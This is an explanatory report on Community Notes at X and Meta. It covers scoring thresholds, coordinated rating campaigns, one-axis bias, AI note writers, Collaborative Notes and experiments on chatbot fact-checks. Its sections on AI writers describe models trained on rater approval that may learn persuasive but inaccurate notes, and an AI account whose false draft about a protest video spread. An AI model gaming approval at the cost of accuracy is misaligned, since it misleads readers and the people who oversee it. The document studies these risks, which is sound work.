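A displayed note can still disappear. In some cases its score must first fall below 0.39, slightly under the threshold for display, so that small changes in the score don't repeatedly hide and restore the note. X locks the status of notes after two weeks. Meta also locks a note two weeks after publication, and lets the post's author request another review by different contributors.

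Meta asks contributors whether a note also belongs on identical or nearly identical posts, and adds it there only if enough of them agree. This is a useful check on claim matching because people can catch a mismatch before the note appears on other posts.

### How many notes appear, and when

Few notes reach readers. Selvam and colleagues analysed X data from January 2025 that contained 1.85 million notes. Only 7.9% of the notes had the status "helpful", while 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Yet 59.7% of the 126.9 million individual ratings were "helpful". Raters often approve of notes, but few notes get enough approval from the combination of raters that the algorithm requires.

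The publication rate on X has also fallen from its peak. Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes rated helpful dropped from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Meta reported in September 2025 that it had published about 6% of its notes.

A low publication rate can weaken the programme, because contributors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. The share of contributors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

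The notes that do appear are often late. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, while the Oversight Board cites another analysis that found an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. A few very late notes can raise an average, but even the 21 hours that Bobek and colleagues measured is long during an emergency. The Board also describes an analysis of five prominent accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots in Britain. The accounts had more than 430 million views, but only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots received a note.

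A note's effect on a post's spread is difficult to measure because posts that receive notes are often unusually popular already. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) therefore compared each noted post with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of posts without notes that had spread similarly before the note appeared. How far the noted post then falls behind its control is an estimate of the note's effect. They found that notes reduced both the spread of false posts and engagement with them.

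A note's benefit over a post's whole life depends heavily on when the note appears. For example, if a post gets 80% of its views before a note appears and the note halves the remaining views, the note prevents 10% of the total. This helps explain why some research cited by the Board concludes that notes may come too late to reduce engagement while a post is spreading fastest. A note can work well on the people who see it and still miss most of the audience, so both findings can be right.

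### Why an accurate post cannot get a confirming note

X has a rule against displaying notes that confirm a post is accurate, although contributors can write them. Suppose a woman correctly posts that the city has moved the polling station, and dozens of people reply that she is lying. Even if a contributor wrote a note linking to the official notice, and people from both parties found it helpful, X wouldn't show it.

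The best outcome for the woman is that her post has no note, but readers can learn very little from that. A post may have no note because it is accurate, because nobody has checked it, or because a good correction is stuck at a score of 0.35. The last case is not rare, since 88.1% of notes are waiting for more ratings.

There are reasonable arguments for the rule. Contributors have limited time, and corrections are more urgent than confirmations. A confirming note would also be a valuable endorsement, so politicians and companies would have a reason to campaign for one. And if some accurate posts carried confirmations, readers might start to distrust accurate posts without them.

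The rule disadvantages truthful people whom others suspect of lying. There may be many of them, since Grok rated about half of the posts in Wack and Warren's study as true. The rule may also affect how people rate notes. A contributor who thinks a post is right can't get a note published in its defence, but can reject the notes against it. This may be one reason raters so often object with "note not needed".

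Meta describes notes more broadly, as background information, a tip or a useful insight. But in its guide, Meta still directs contributors to potentially misleading or confusing posts, so an author under unfair suspicion can't count on its notes either to confirm that their post is accurate.

### Whether agreement tracks accuracy

The algorithm measures agreement, so its value as a correction system depends on whether opposing groups are more likely to agree on accurate notes than on inaccurate ones. There is good reason to expect this, because supporters of rival parties tend to make different mistakes about political claims. When both approve a note, their approval is less likely to be due to bias towards one party.

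The argument for requiring agreement between opposing camps depends on their mistakes being independent. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 notes, 700 of them accurate, and each camp approves 80% of the accurate notes and 30% of the inaccurate ones. Publishing every note approved by a single camp would release 560 accurate notes and 90 inaccurate ones, an error rate of 14%. If the two camps judge independently, they both approve 448 accurate notes and 27 inaccurate ones, so publishing only those notes lowers the error rate to 6%.

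But if both camps believe the same inaccurate notes, all 90 are still published. They now make up 17% of the published notes, so requiring agreement has slightly raised the error rate. Copied sources cause the same problem in credibility scoring.

People in opposing parties make some of the same mistakes. A fluent but wrong explanation of a drug trial may persuade both sides, because few people on either side know enough to see the error. The health notes in *Beyond the Crowd* suggest that this happens.

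Research on crowds provides some support for the assumption. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people identified misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. Those groups were more balanced than volunteers who choose what to rate, and identifying misinformation differs from judging whether a note is helpful. The Oversight Board cites research that found crowd evaluations less accurate than professional ones.

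The accuracy of notes may depend partly on professional fact-checkers. One study cited by the Board found that fact-checking organisations were the third most used reference in notes worldwide. The decline in fact-checking could therefore weaken notes as well as chatbots.

A lack of agreement is much weaker evidence that a note is wrong. In another study that the Board cites, 74% of misleading posts on X for which someone had written an accurate note never displayed it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told the Board that about half of notes were on "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. This is to be expected from the algorithm if one camp rejects an accurate note because of whom it embarrasses.

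A strict threshold may still be worthwhile, because publishing more notes could let in more bad ones and reduce trust in the programme. But while a displayed note is moderately good evidence about a claim's accuracy, a missing note is almost no evidence.

### Manufactured agreement and organised rejection

Agreement is even less informative when people coordinate their ratings. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the conspiracy account Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim gained "helpful" status about three hours after the post. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about 24 hours the note lost that status. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

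The appeal probably contributed to the note's disappearance, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. About 30% of displayed notes in the sample described in the first section later disappeared, and some would have done so without a campaign. Still, a public figure with a large following can recruit raters far more easily than a note's anonymous author can.

Selvam and colleagues studied whether a coordinated group could make a weak note appear to have support from both sides. They used historical data and simulations and did not manipulate notes on the live platform. Among notes with at least ten ratings and scores below the median, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten additional ratings. Under narrower assumptions about the attackers' accounts, the figure was 7.0%. None of the notes that had already scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could have crossed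 it with so few ratings.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The score is the height of a fitted line at zero, and one unusual rating can tilt the line enough to raise that height. An honest contributor who rejects a note could therefore help it, though this should be rare.

The 10.7% figure applies only to the core model, without X's other safeguards. It also assumes that nobody else rates the note during the attack, but a newly displayed note attracts attention and may quickly lose its status. However, the researchers used a simplified search for the most effective ratings, so an attack might need even fewer.

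In response to this work, X added a safeguard that recalculates a note's score using only ratings from contributors X asked to rate it, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. This makes manipulation harder because members of a coordinated group can't choose whom X asks. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X sampled 1% of raters, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. This estimate doesn't measure how much manipulation the safeguard has stopped.

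Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and another is a former intern on the team. Their involvement made it easier to fix the weakness before publication, but they also have an interest in showing that the fix works. X publishes the code and, after a 48-hour delay, the ratings, so independent researchers can test whether the fix works.

Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings so they could set each note's true helpfulness in advance. In a simple test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of those it published were unhelpful. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as unevenly as on X. Even with honest raters, the algorithm missed more than 40% of the helpful notes under every set of conditions. When the notes were highly polarised,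 almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

The simulation also included raters who deliberately rejected helpful notes. When about 12% of all raters did this consistently, the system published no helpful notes. X filters out people whose ratings often conflict with the final results, but beyond that point these raters were changing the results, so the filter stopped catching them.

These numbers depend on how the researchers modeled people, and the simulation sets helpfulness as a parameter rather than checking notes against facts. Recruiting 12% of all raters would also be hard on a large platform. A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) cites reports that Meta had admitted more than 250,000 contributors, and 12% of 250,000 is 30,000 people. A campaign against a few notes would need far fewer people, because only those who rate those notes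 matter.

Meta told the Board that it had not detected any coordinated manipulation. Outsiders can't verify this, because neither Meta nor TikTok published data like X's at the time of the submission. Meta says it plans to release comparable data.

### Giving some raters more influence

Goyal and colleagues propose changing the model itself. The present algorithm treats all raters as equally informative once it has accounted for generosity and viewpoint, so someone who rates carelessly adds as much to a note's score as someone who reads every source. New raters are a particular weakness because the penalties keep their factors close to zero, which makes them appear neutral when the algorithm has almost no data on them.

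Their version adds one number for each rater:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + (sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater factor × note factor).

Sensitivity is high for people whose ratings follow note quality after the model removes the effects of generosity and viewpoint. It is close to zero for people whose ratings look like noise after this adjustment, so their ratings have little effect on the score.

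The new model was tested on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. For notes with many ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the old model's accuracy. If ratings arrived at a steady pace, a note that now takes 20 hours to gather enough might take 12 to 15. Simulated attacks also moved the scores of targeted notes much less than under the old model.

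"Accuracy" here means how close an early score comes to the score a note would have with many more ratings. The model has no outside information about whether a note is true. It gives more influence to raters who agree with quality scores that come from other raters, which is the same circularity as in source scoring. On a technical health claim, for example, a few doctors who reject a popular but mistaken note could lose influence because they are right. The proposal should make the system faster and harder to manipulate, but it doesn't correct mistakes that both sides share.

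### One axis for every country

The model places every rater on a single scale. On 26 March 2026, the Oversight Board made this one of its main objections to expanding Meta's notes beyond the United States. Meta had asked which countries it should leave out, and the Board advised "extreme caution" where the disagreements that drive violence don't follow a single division.

The algorithm learns whichever division best explains the ratings, which may not be the one that matters most. An expert consulted by the Board gave the example of a country with a clear divide between liberals and conservatives, where contributors' ratings mainly depend on whether a post supports a particular football star. The algorithm would then look for agreement between the star's fans and everyone else. A note could satisfy both groups and still have support from only one political camp.

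Shared prejudice is a more serious problem. Suppose a country has two rival parties, and an ethnic minority makes up 5% of the raters in each. A note falsely blames the minority for a fire. Every minority rater rejects it, and every other rater marks it helpful. If the algorithm has learned the division between the parties, the note has 95% support in each party. Calculated as in the polling station example, its score is 0.45, which passes the threshold. If the algorithm had learned the division between the majority and the minority, the same ratings would give a score of 0.

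The Board describes evidence from South Asian organisations that majority groups dominate notes in India, where political divisions involve religion, caste, language and ethnicity. It calls the evidence limited but considers the risk plausible enough for Meta to examine.

One possible remedy is to add more dimensions to the model, and experts told the Board that there was no technical reason not to. However, Goyal and colleagues point out that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, so there may not be enough data to estimate several viewpoints for each person. Selvam and colleagues add that the extra dimensions might capture differences in writing style or humour, and the algorithm would then require agreement between people who like jokes and people who don't. Requiring agreement on more dimensions could also reduce the already small share of notes that appear.

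The evidence that one dimension is enough comes mainly from the United States. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which a single dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in Congress. That is a reasonable argument for using one dimension on American political posts, but a weak one for using it in India or a country at war. Even in the United States, a small minority that both parties dislike could face the problem in the fire example.

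The Board also recommended that Meta initially leave out countries with repressive human rights records, histories of large disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access, and not introduce notes during crises or long conflicts. It asked Meta to report every six months on how it was applying these criteria. The opinion isn't binding, according to Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*.

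Meta said in *Community Notes PAO* (June 2026) that it would implement the recommendation "in part". It said it would fully consider the Board's criteria and might develop a risk matrix for choosing countries. It also recognised that harms caused by notes should weigh more heavily than their failure to stop misinformation. It did not address the objection to using a single axis.

In September, Meta began testing in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose governments have jailed critics. The Board had advised leaving such countries out of the initial rollout until Meta could show that its privacy protections withstand attack. People there can already sign up as contributors, and the Board had warned that data about participation could reveal their political opinions. Meta can reply that it isn't publishing notes in those countries yet, and that the Board wanted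 testing before any launch.

Meta told the Board that its tests would examine how the algorithm works in each place. The Board urged Meta to publish the results before launching. That would let people in Bolivia, for example, see whether the algorithm had learned a division that matters there.

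## Notes written by AI and rated by people

Community Notes is slow partly because a volunteer has to notice a post, research it and write a correction before anyone can rate the correction. A language model can do this work in minutes. X admitted its first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. By June 2026, one AI writer, run by SpaceXAI itself, was producing 52% of the notes that raters approved for display (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). People still do all the rating, but software now makes many of the earlier decisions.

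### The plan

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose that people and models both write notes, which all go into one pool that only people rate. They argue that readers trust notes because of who approves them, so a change of writers shouldn't damage that trust. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X.

The ratings would also train a reward model to predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft. The system would use those predictions to calculate the draft's expected helpfulness score, and would adjust the writing model to produce drafts with higher scores. A draft likely to please 90% of one camp and 30% of the other would score lower than one likely to please 70% of each.

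The most serious of the four risks Li and colleagues identify in their proposal is that a model trained on ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, because ratings don't always reflect accuracy. To help raters catch such notes, one AI could attack a note's sources and logic while another defends it. Li and colleagues concede that these AIs could make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the note.

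AI writers may also settle on a bland, inoffensive style, so the proposal would reward some drafts for novelty. People may lose interest in writing notes when AI does it faster, though AI research assistants might make it easier for them to continue. Finally, too many drafts could overwhelm the raters. The suggested remedy is to reuse approved notes on similar posts and let users reject a bad match without rejecting the note. This would save many ratings but bring back the errors of claim matching.

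### What X requires of an AI writer

AI writers choose posts from feeds that X compiles using users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt. A single user asking Grok "is this true?" can be enough to put a post in the largest feed. Much of the demand for notes is unmet. *Fact-check?* found that most of the posts people had asked Grok about had no note. When X did display one, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

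Before a new AI writer's notes can go to raters, its 50 most recent drafts have to pass three checks, which don't establish whether the notes are true. At least 95% must contain working links, and a classifier must label at least 98% as not abusive. Enough of the drafts must also score well on ClaimOpinion, a model X uses to predict whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

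After that, the number of notes a writer can submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes.

An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. These thresholds are demanding, since human notes average 1.4% on the same measure. The hit rate normally excludes notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no final status.

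### An AI writer with published code

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer and published its code and prompts. Both had also worked on the 2025 proposal. Their program works in five steps:

1. It collects the post's text and date, any pictures or video stills, and any post it quotes or replies to.
2. Grok 4 Fast searches the web and X for evidence. The prompt asks for sources from the left, centre and right, and for signs that people are treating the post as a joke.
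3. GPT-5 mini decides whether to write a note. It rejected 29.0% of posts because they didn't seem to need one and another 6.9% because there wasn't enough evidence.
4. GPT-5 mini drafts a note of under 280 characters with at least one link.
5. The program checks the link, the length and the ClaimOpinion score, then submits the note.

The third step is a useful safeguard, given how rarely Grok declines to answer users on X. But the program sometimes skipped posts when evidence was available. People wrote notes on 45% of the posts it had skipped for lack of evidence, and raters approved a human note on 12%. Among sports posts in this group, people wrote notes on 94%. These note writers may have known where to find evidence or may have been watching the match.

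### Higher ratings, but fewer notes displayed

From November 2025 to January 2026, the program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People also wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, who could see which notes AI had written.

They put the ratings on X's scale from 0 to 1 and used a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual raters and notes. For a rater in the middle of the political scale, the model predicts an average rating of 0.785 for a human note and 0.889 for an AI note, a difference of 0.104. The difference depends on the rater's politics:

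AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²,

where f is the rater factor, with positive numbers for people who lean right. The advantage is 0.100 for a left-leaning rater at −0.5 but only 0.013 for a right-leaning rater at +0.5. Beyond about +0.55 the equation favours human notes, although a curve fitted to everyone is least reliable at the extremes. In the simple averages, AI notes got a higher share of "helpful" ratings from left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters.

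Only 13.07% of the AI notes reached the status required for display, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Timing explains much of the gap. The program received a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write notes at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. By the end, the median AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

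Because of shrinkage, a note with fewer ratings scores lower than an equally popular note with more. In the earlier example, where every rater approves of the note, it would score 0.34 after 22 ratings, below the 0.40 threshold, and 0.42 after 51, above it.

To remove this difference, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that all notes on a post had the same raters, and then recalculated the scores. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant advantage. Of the AI notes, 2.40% reached the display threshold, compared with 1.89% of the human notes, but this difference was not statistically significant. Both shares are low because discarding most of the ratings increases the shrinkage.

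The method cannot remove every effect of timing. Someone who reads a human note first may judge the AI note by what the human note taught them, and the data don't record the reading order. Other checks also suggest that the AI's advantage is slight:

- Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, raters approved 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be chance.
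- When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note won 15.8% and the human note 13.2%.
- In direct comparisons of helpfulness scores, the AI note won 52.3% of pairs, but only 46.4% when every post counted equally.

The evidence suggests that raters found this program's notes about as good as human notes, and perhaps a little better. The lower display rate still matters because readers only benefit from notes they can see, and a well-written note that arrives too late to gather ratings doesn't reach them.

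On matched posts, raters said an AI note was not needed in 36.6% of their less favourable ratings, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The program often took jokes and opinions literally. Raters complained less about bias and poor sources in AI notes than in human notes, but chose "incorrect" about equally often for both.

### Why the studies disagree

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, reaches a much more favourable conclusion. It covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. Raters approved 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes.

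| | Li and Bakker | R Street Institute |
|---|---|---|
| AI writers | One program | 24 accounts |
| Human notes in the comparison | On the same posts | On any post |
| AI notes approved | 13.07% | 18.0% |
| Human notes approved | 18.02% | 8.9% |

The biggest difference is that people did twice as well in Li and Bakker's study, probably because it covered posts that several users had already flagged. A note on one of those posts has a better chance than a note on an obscure post that few raters will see. R Street compared AI notes, which come from X's feeds, with everything that people wrote.

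The human total also includes notes confirming that a post is accurate. X never displays these notes, and AI writers can't submit them. People labelled 17.6% of their notes this way. If none of the approved human notes were confirmations, excluding confirmations would raise the human approval rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%, which would narrow AI's lead but not eliminate it.

R Street also calculates a "verdict success rate", the number of helpful notes divided by all notes rated either helpful or not helpful in the end. AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. R Street treats this as a measure of quality because it leaves out notes that never got enough ratings. Using this measure would reverse the result for Li and Bakker's program, which would score about 92% against 81% for people, even though raters approved fewer of its notes.

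The verdict success rate excludes most notes, and the excluded ones may be worse. R Street estimates that if 7,040 neglected AI notes had received enough ratings, about 6,193 of them would have been approved. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones that got a verdict. But raters choose what to rate, and may have skipped many of these notes because they seemed pointless.

Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports on an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in which AI notes were "not obviously better or worse" than notes written by people. Raters who reached a verdict found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones. The analysis covered eight AI accounts over roughly two months, when there were few AI notes. R Street counted 93 in September 2025, compared with 8,109 in February 2026.

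Timing may not explain the whole disagreement, because R Street found that AI had a higher verdict success rate in every month it studied. Differences between writers probably matter too, since the Tow Center found that some bots did much better than others. In R Street's data, the seven most productive AI accounts all had verdict success rates above 86%, while two smaller ones had 31.6% and 46.2%. An average for "AI notes" mostly reflects the bots that write the most, so it is a poor guide to how a new bot will perform.

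### When AI also edits the note

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When an established contributor requests a note, Grok writes a draft, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. The system then "decides whether the new version is a meaningful improvement", in X's words as quoted in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

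Suppose Grok drafts a note on the locked polling station and links to a newspaper article. One contributor suggests linking to the city's official notice, another wants to add the new address, and a third says the post is a joke that needs no note. If this were an ordinary note, its writer would weigh these suggestions, but in a Collaborative Note the software decides which to accept and whether to replace the draft. Contributors then rate the result.

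When the system revises a note, people lose editorial control but keep a veto over whether it is displayed. They can block a bad revision because it still needs approval from both camps. But they can only approve or reject the version the system gives them. A contributor who prefers the previous draft can write a separate note but can't restore the old one.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts, up to 5 May 2026. They used a language model to judge which suggestions were adopted in the next version. The system adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of editing suggestions, but only 1.2% of value judgements. It also rarely acted on comments about whether a post needed a note, which made up about a fifth of all suggestions. This makes the process poorly suited to correcting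 AI's main weakness, writing notes that aren't needed, because better wording can't fix that.

Feedback improved the notes. Final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts, although scores often fell in between. But only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Collaborative Notes had a median of five raters, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. X treats each version as a new note, so its ratings start from zero. De and colleagues suggest carrying forward some of the earlier ratings.

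The feature can still be useful despite its low success rate. About three quarters of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other note, so some of these posts may have been harder to correct or less popular with raters.

### Rater workload and what raters never see

A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X can display it. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten. Every extra draft needs ratings from the same volunteers, whose time is limited, so the proposal's warning about overload was reasonable.

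So far, raters' time has produced more approved notes when spent on AI notes than on human ones. R Street found that people cast 304 ratings for each approved AI note and 908 for each approved human note. In June 2026, notes from SpaceXAI's own program, the Community Writer, received 22% of ratings and made up 52% of approved notes. R Street also found that raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which would amount to about 6,900 wasted hours at a minute and a half each.

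The Community Writer reduces the number of ratings it needs from people by predicting what they will approve. One model selects promising posts, and others reject weak drafts. In the largest feed, the first model selects only 17.1% of posts. The full feed includes 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote an approved note, but the selected posts include only 55.8%, so the model discards about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had such a note.

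Another model monitors the ratings after publication and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It checks every minute and can delete a note after three ratings if its confidence is high enough. Suppose an accurate note about a bribery case embarrasses one party, and its first few raters include that party's supporters. The model may delete the note before most contributors have seen it, based on a prediction of how they would rate it. The note might never have won approval anyway, and someone else can write another.

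AI-written notes can also spread false claims without raters' approval. An AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the video was from October 2025 and that raters never approved the note. But contributors can see drafts, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes from the account since 1 September, more than from any other contributor.

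### Writing for approval

X lets AI writers with a higher hit rate submit more notes, which strongly rewards writing notes that raters approve. Suppose an AI writer drafts 900 accurate notes and 100 inaccurate ones. Raters approve 20% of the accurate notes and 5% of the inaccurate ones, and mark none as "not helpful". Of the writer's 185 approved notes, five, or 2.7%, are inaccurate.

Training on ratings makes the AI writer's notes more convincing, so raters approve 25% of the accurate notes and 20% of the inaccurate ones. Of the 245 notes now displayed, 20 (8.2%) are wrong, three times the earlier share. But because the hit rate has risen from 18.5% to 24.5%, X's formula would raise the writer's daily limit from 410 notes to 500.

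These figures are invented, and training could instead make notes more accurate by teaching the model to find better sources. The Community Writer works on substance as well as wording. For example, it checks pictures in a post against the sources it cites, and it can decline to write when it can't find good evidence. But SpaceXAI trained one of its two writing models on what people had previously found helpful, and several of its filters predict whether people will approve of a note.

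The studies of AI notes don't show which effect is stronger, because Li and Bakker, R Street and X's own team all measured approval. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that was before X allowed AI to write notes. An independent check of a random sample of displayed AI notes would be much better evidence.

Control over the writing is also concentrated. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A fault in one of these programs can appear in thousands of notes, whereas a volunteer who misunderstands a topic may write a few bad ones. The Community Writer's code is public, which helps outsiders find such faults, but X runs both the program and the platform. X's Keith Coleman told Indicator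 that the growing number of approved AI notes shows that people value them.

### Whether people keep taking part

The system needs volunteers to rate notes even if machines write them all. Zhou and Hou found a shortfall in Community Notes activity after Grok's launch, which gives some reason to worry that chatbots drive volunteers away.

They measured the shortfall against a projection from the previous three months, which assumes that the old trend would have continued. If volunteers were leaving faster for some other reason, the shortfall would include departures that Grok didn't cause. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* reports that between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote notes in 2024, and that the number mostly declined in 2025. But Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* found that the number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025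 while the worldwide total shrank. Anyone who attributes the decline to a general effect of chatbots would have to explain why Japanese was an exception.

Bobek and colleagues found no link between Grok requests and helpful notes. This is compatible with Zhou and Hou's findings, because Grok could reduce volunteers' overall activity without changing which posts they choose. Both studies concern a chatbot that answers questions, and their data predate AI note writers.

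The evidence on AI note writers is mixed. R Street found that people continued to write roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, which suggests that AI notes were supplementing human ones up to March 2026. Miller and colleagues also call AI writing additive, and report that the number of notes approved each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

Their own figures raise doubts about that description. For every 100 approved notes a day before AI writers arrived, there are now 186. If the Community Writer still produces 52% of them, as it did in June, it accounts for about 97 and all other writers for about 89. Those other writers include bots, so people would be producing at least 11% fewer approved notes than before. Some people may have left for unrelated reasons, and others may have found that a bot had already corrected the post. Among posts with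 an approved note in June, 42% had no human draft. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note, but the result would be the same if volunteers had stopped trying to compete.

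## What reliance on automated verdicts does to human judgement

### When it makes sense to defer

People who see a label, a note or a chatbot's reply still have to decide whether to believe it. Trusting a machine over one's own judgement is often sensible. Suppose a nurse reads that her county has closed its only maternity ward. On claims like this, she is right 60% of the time, a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 42% of such claims, and the chatbot will be right in 86% of those disagreements. If she always overrules it, she will still be right only 60% of the time.

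The calculation changes if she has information that the chatbot lacks. If she worked on the ward this morning, she should trust her own judgement. She also needs some idea of how reliable the chatbot is on this kind of claim. For the disputed posts that people send to Grok, 90% is probably too high, since professional fact-checkers disagreed about four in ten of them.

### Experiments in which AI verdicts help

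Version 2 of *@Grok Is This True?* includes a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Responses divided along party lines when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when it came from Perplexity.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's political leaning matters. Across two studies, 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. One used left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning viewpoint, and the other was set up the same way for the right.

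Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by about one point and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8. The chatbot's politics made little difference. The main exception was in the first study, where true headlines that favoured the other side gained less trust if the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant. When given a choice in the second study, 88.8% of liberals still chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

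The two papers may differ on partisanship because Grok is a famous product with a famous owner, whereas the chatbots in He and colleagues' study had no reputation. In that study, nobody rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

### Wrong and inconclusive verdicts

The chatbots correctly labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines, depending on the study, the chatbot and whether the headlines were true. Their mistakes also affected people. The table shows the average change in trust on the five-point scale, with results from the first study before those from the second.

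| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | "Unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.63, +0.19 |
| False headlines | −0.78, −0.85 | +0.45, +0.27 | −0.49, −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it, so participants apparently could hardly tell the two apart. They resisted more when a chatbot endorsed a false headline. By these figures, a chatbot only has to be right about half the time to raise average trust in true headlines, if "unverifiable" verdicts are left out. But even when readers as a whole become better informed, the writer of a wrongly rejected story loses almost a full point of trust.

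Declining to give a verdict also affects trust. The label "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both studies and in true headlines in the first, although not every change was statistically significant. The label could hurt someone who reports a real event before other evidence exists.

The evidence that readers check a chatbot's answers well is weak. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but over-reliance on the chatbot persisted. Some participants checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

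*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify an AI's answer. People who received a language model's explanation relied on the AI more, and missed more of its errors, than people who had only the source document. A tool that offered supporting information without recommending a decision reduced reliance, sometimes too much. Readers who get a verdict along with the evidence may not go on to check the evidence.

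*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of data-driven articles, suggests that leaving the final decision to a human can add little. Most participants let an AI checker make a first assessment and then decided for themselves. On the misleading claims, the checker was right in 12 of 29 cases and the participants in 15. One participant stopped using the checker for the rest of the session after a single wrong verdict, which is an overreaction if the tool is usually right.

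### Why an earlier experiment found no benefit

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their paper, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024, showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw human ones and others saw or could choose to see verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5. The main measure was discernment:

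discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed.

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.06 percentage points. ChatGPT verdicts that participants had to view lowered it by 4.50 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Yet ChatGPT had correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two.

ChatGPT was good at identifying false headlines but bad at identifying true ones. Of 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Human fact-checks had helped mainly with these true headlines, increasing belief in them by 15.63 points, and had hardly changed belief in the false ones.

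The harm was clearest where ChatGPT's verdicts were wrong or uncertain. Belief in true headlines that it labelled false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines that it labelled uncertain rose by 9.12 points. People who chose to see the verdicts were also more likely to believe false headlines, including those correctly labelled false. But those people may already have differed from the others, so this doesn't show that reading the verdicts misled them.

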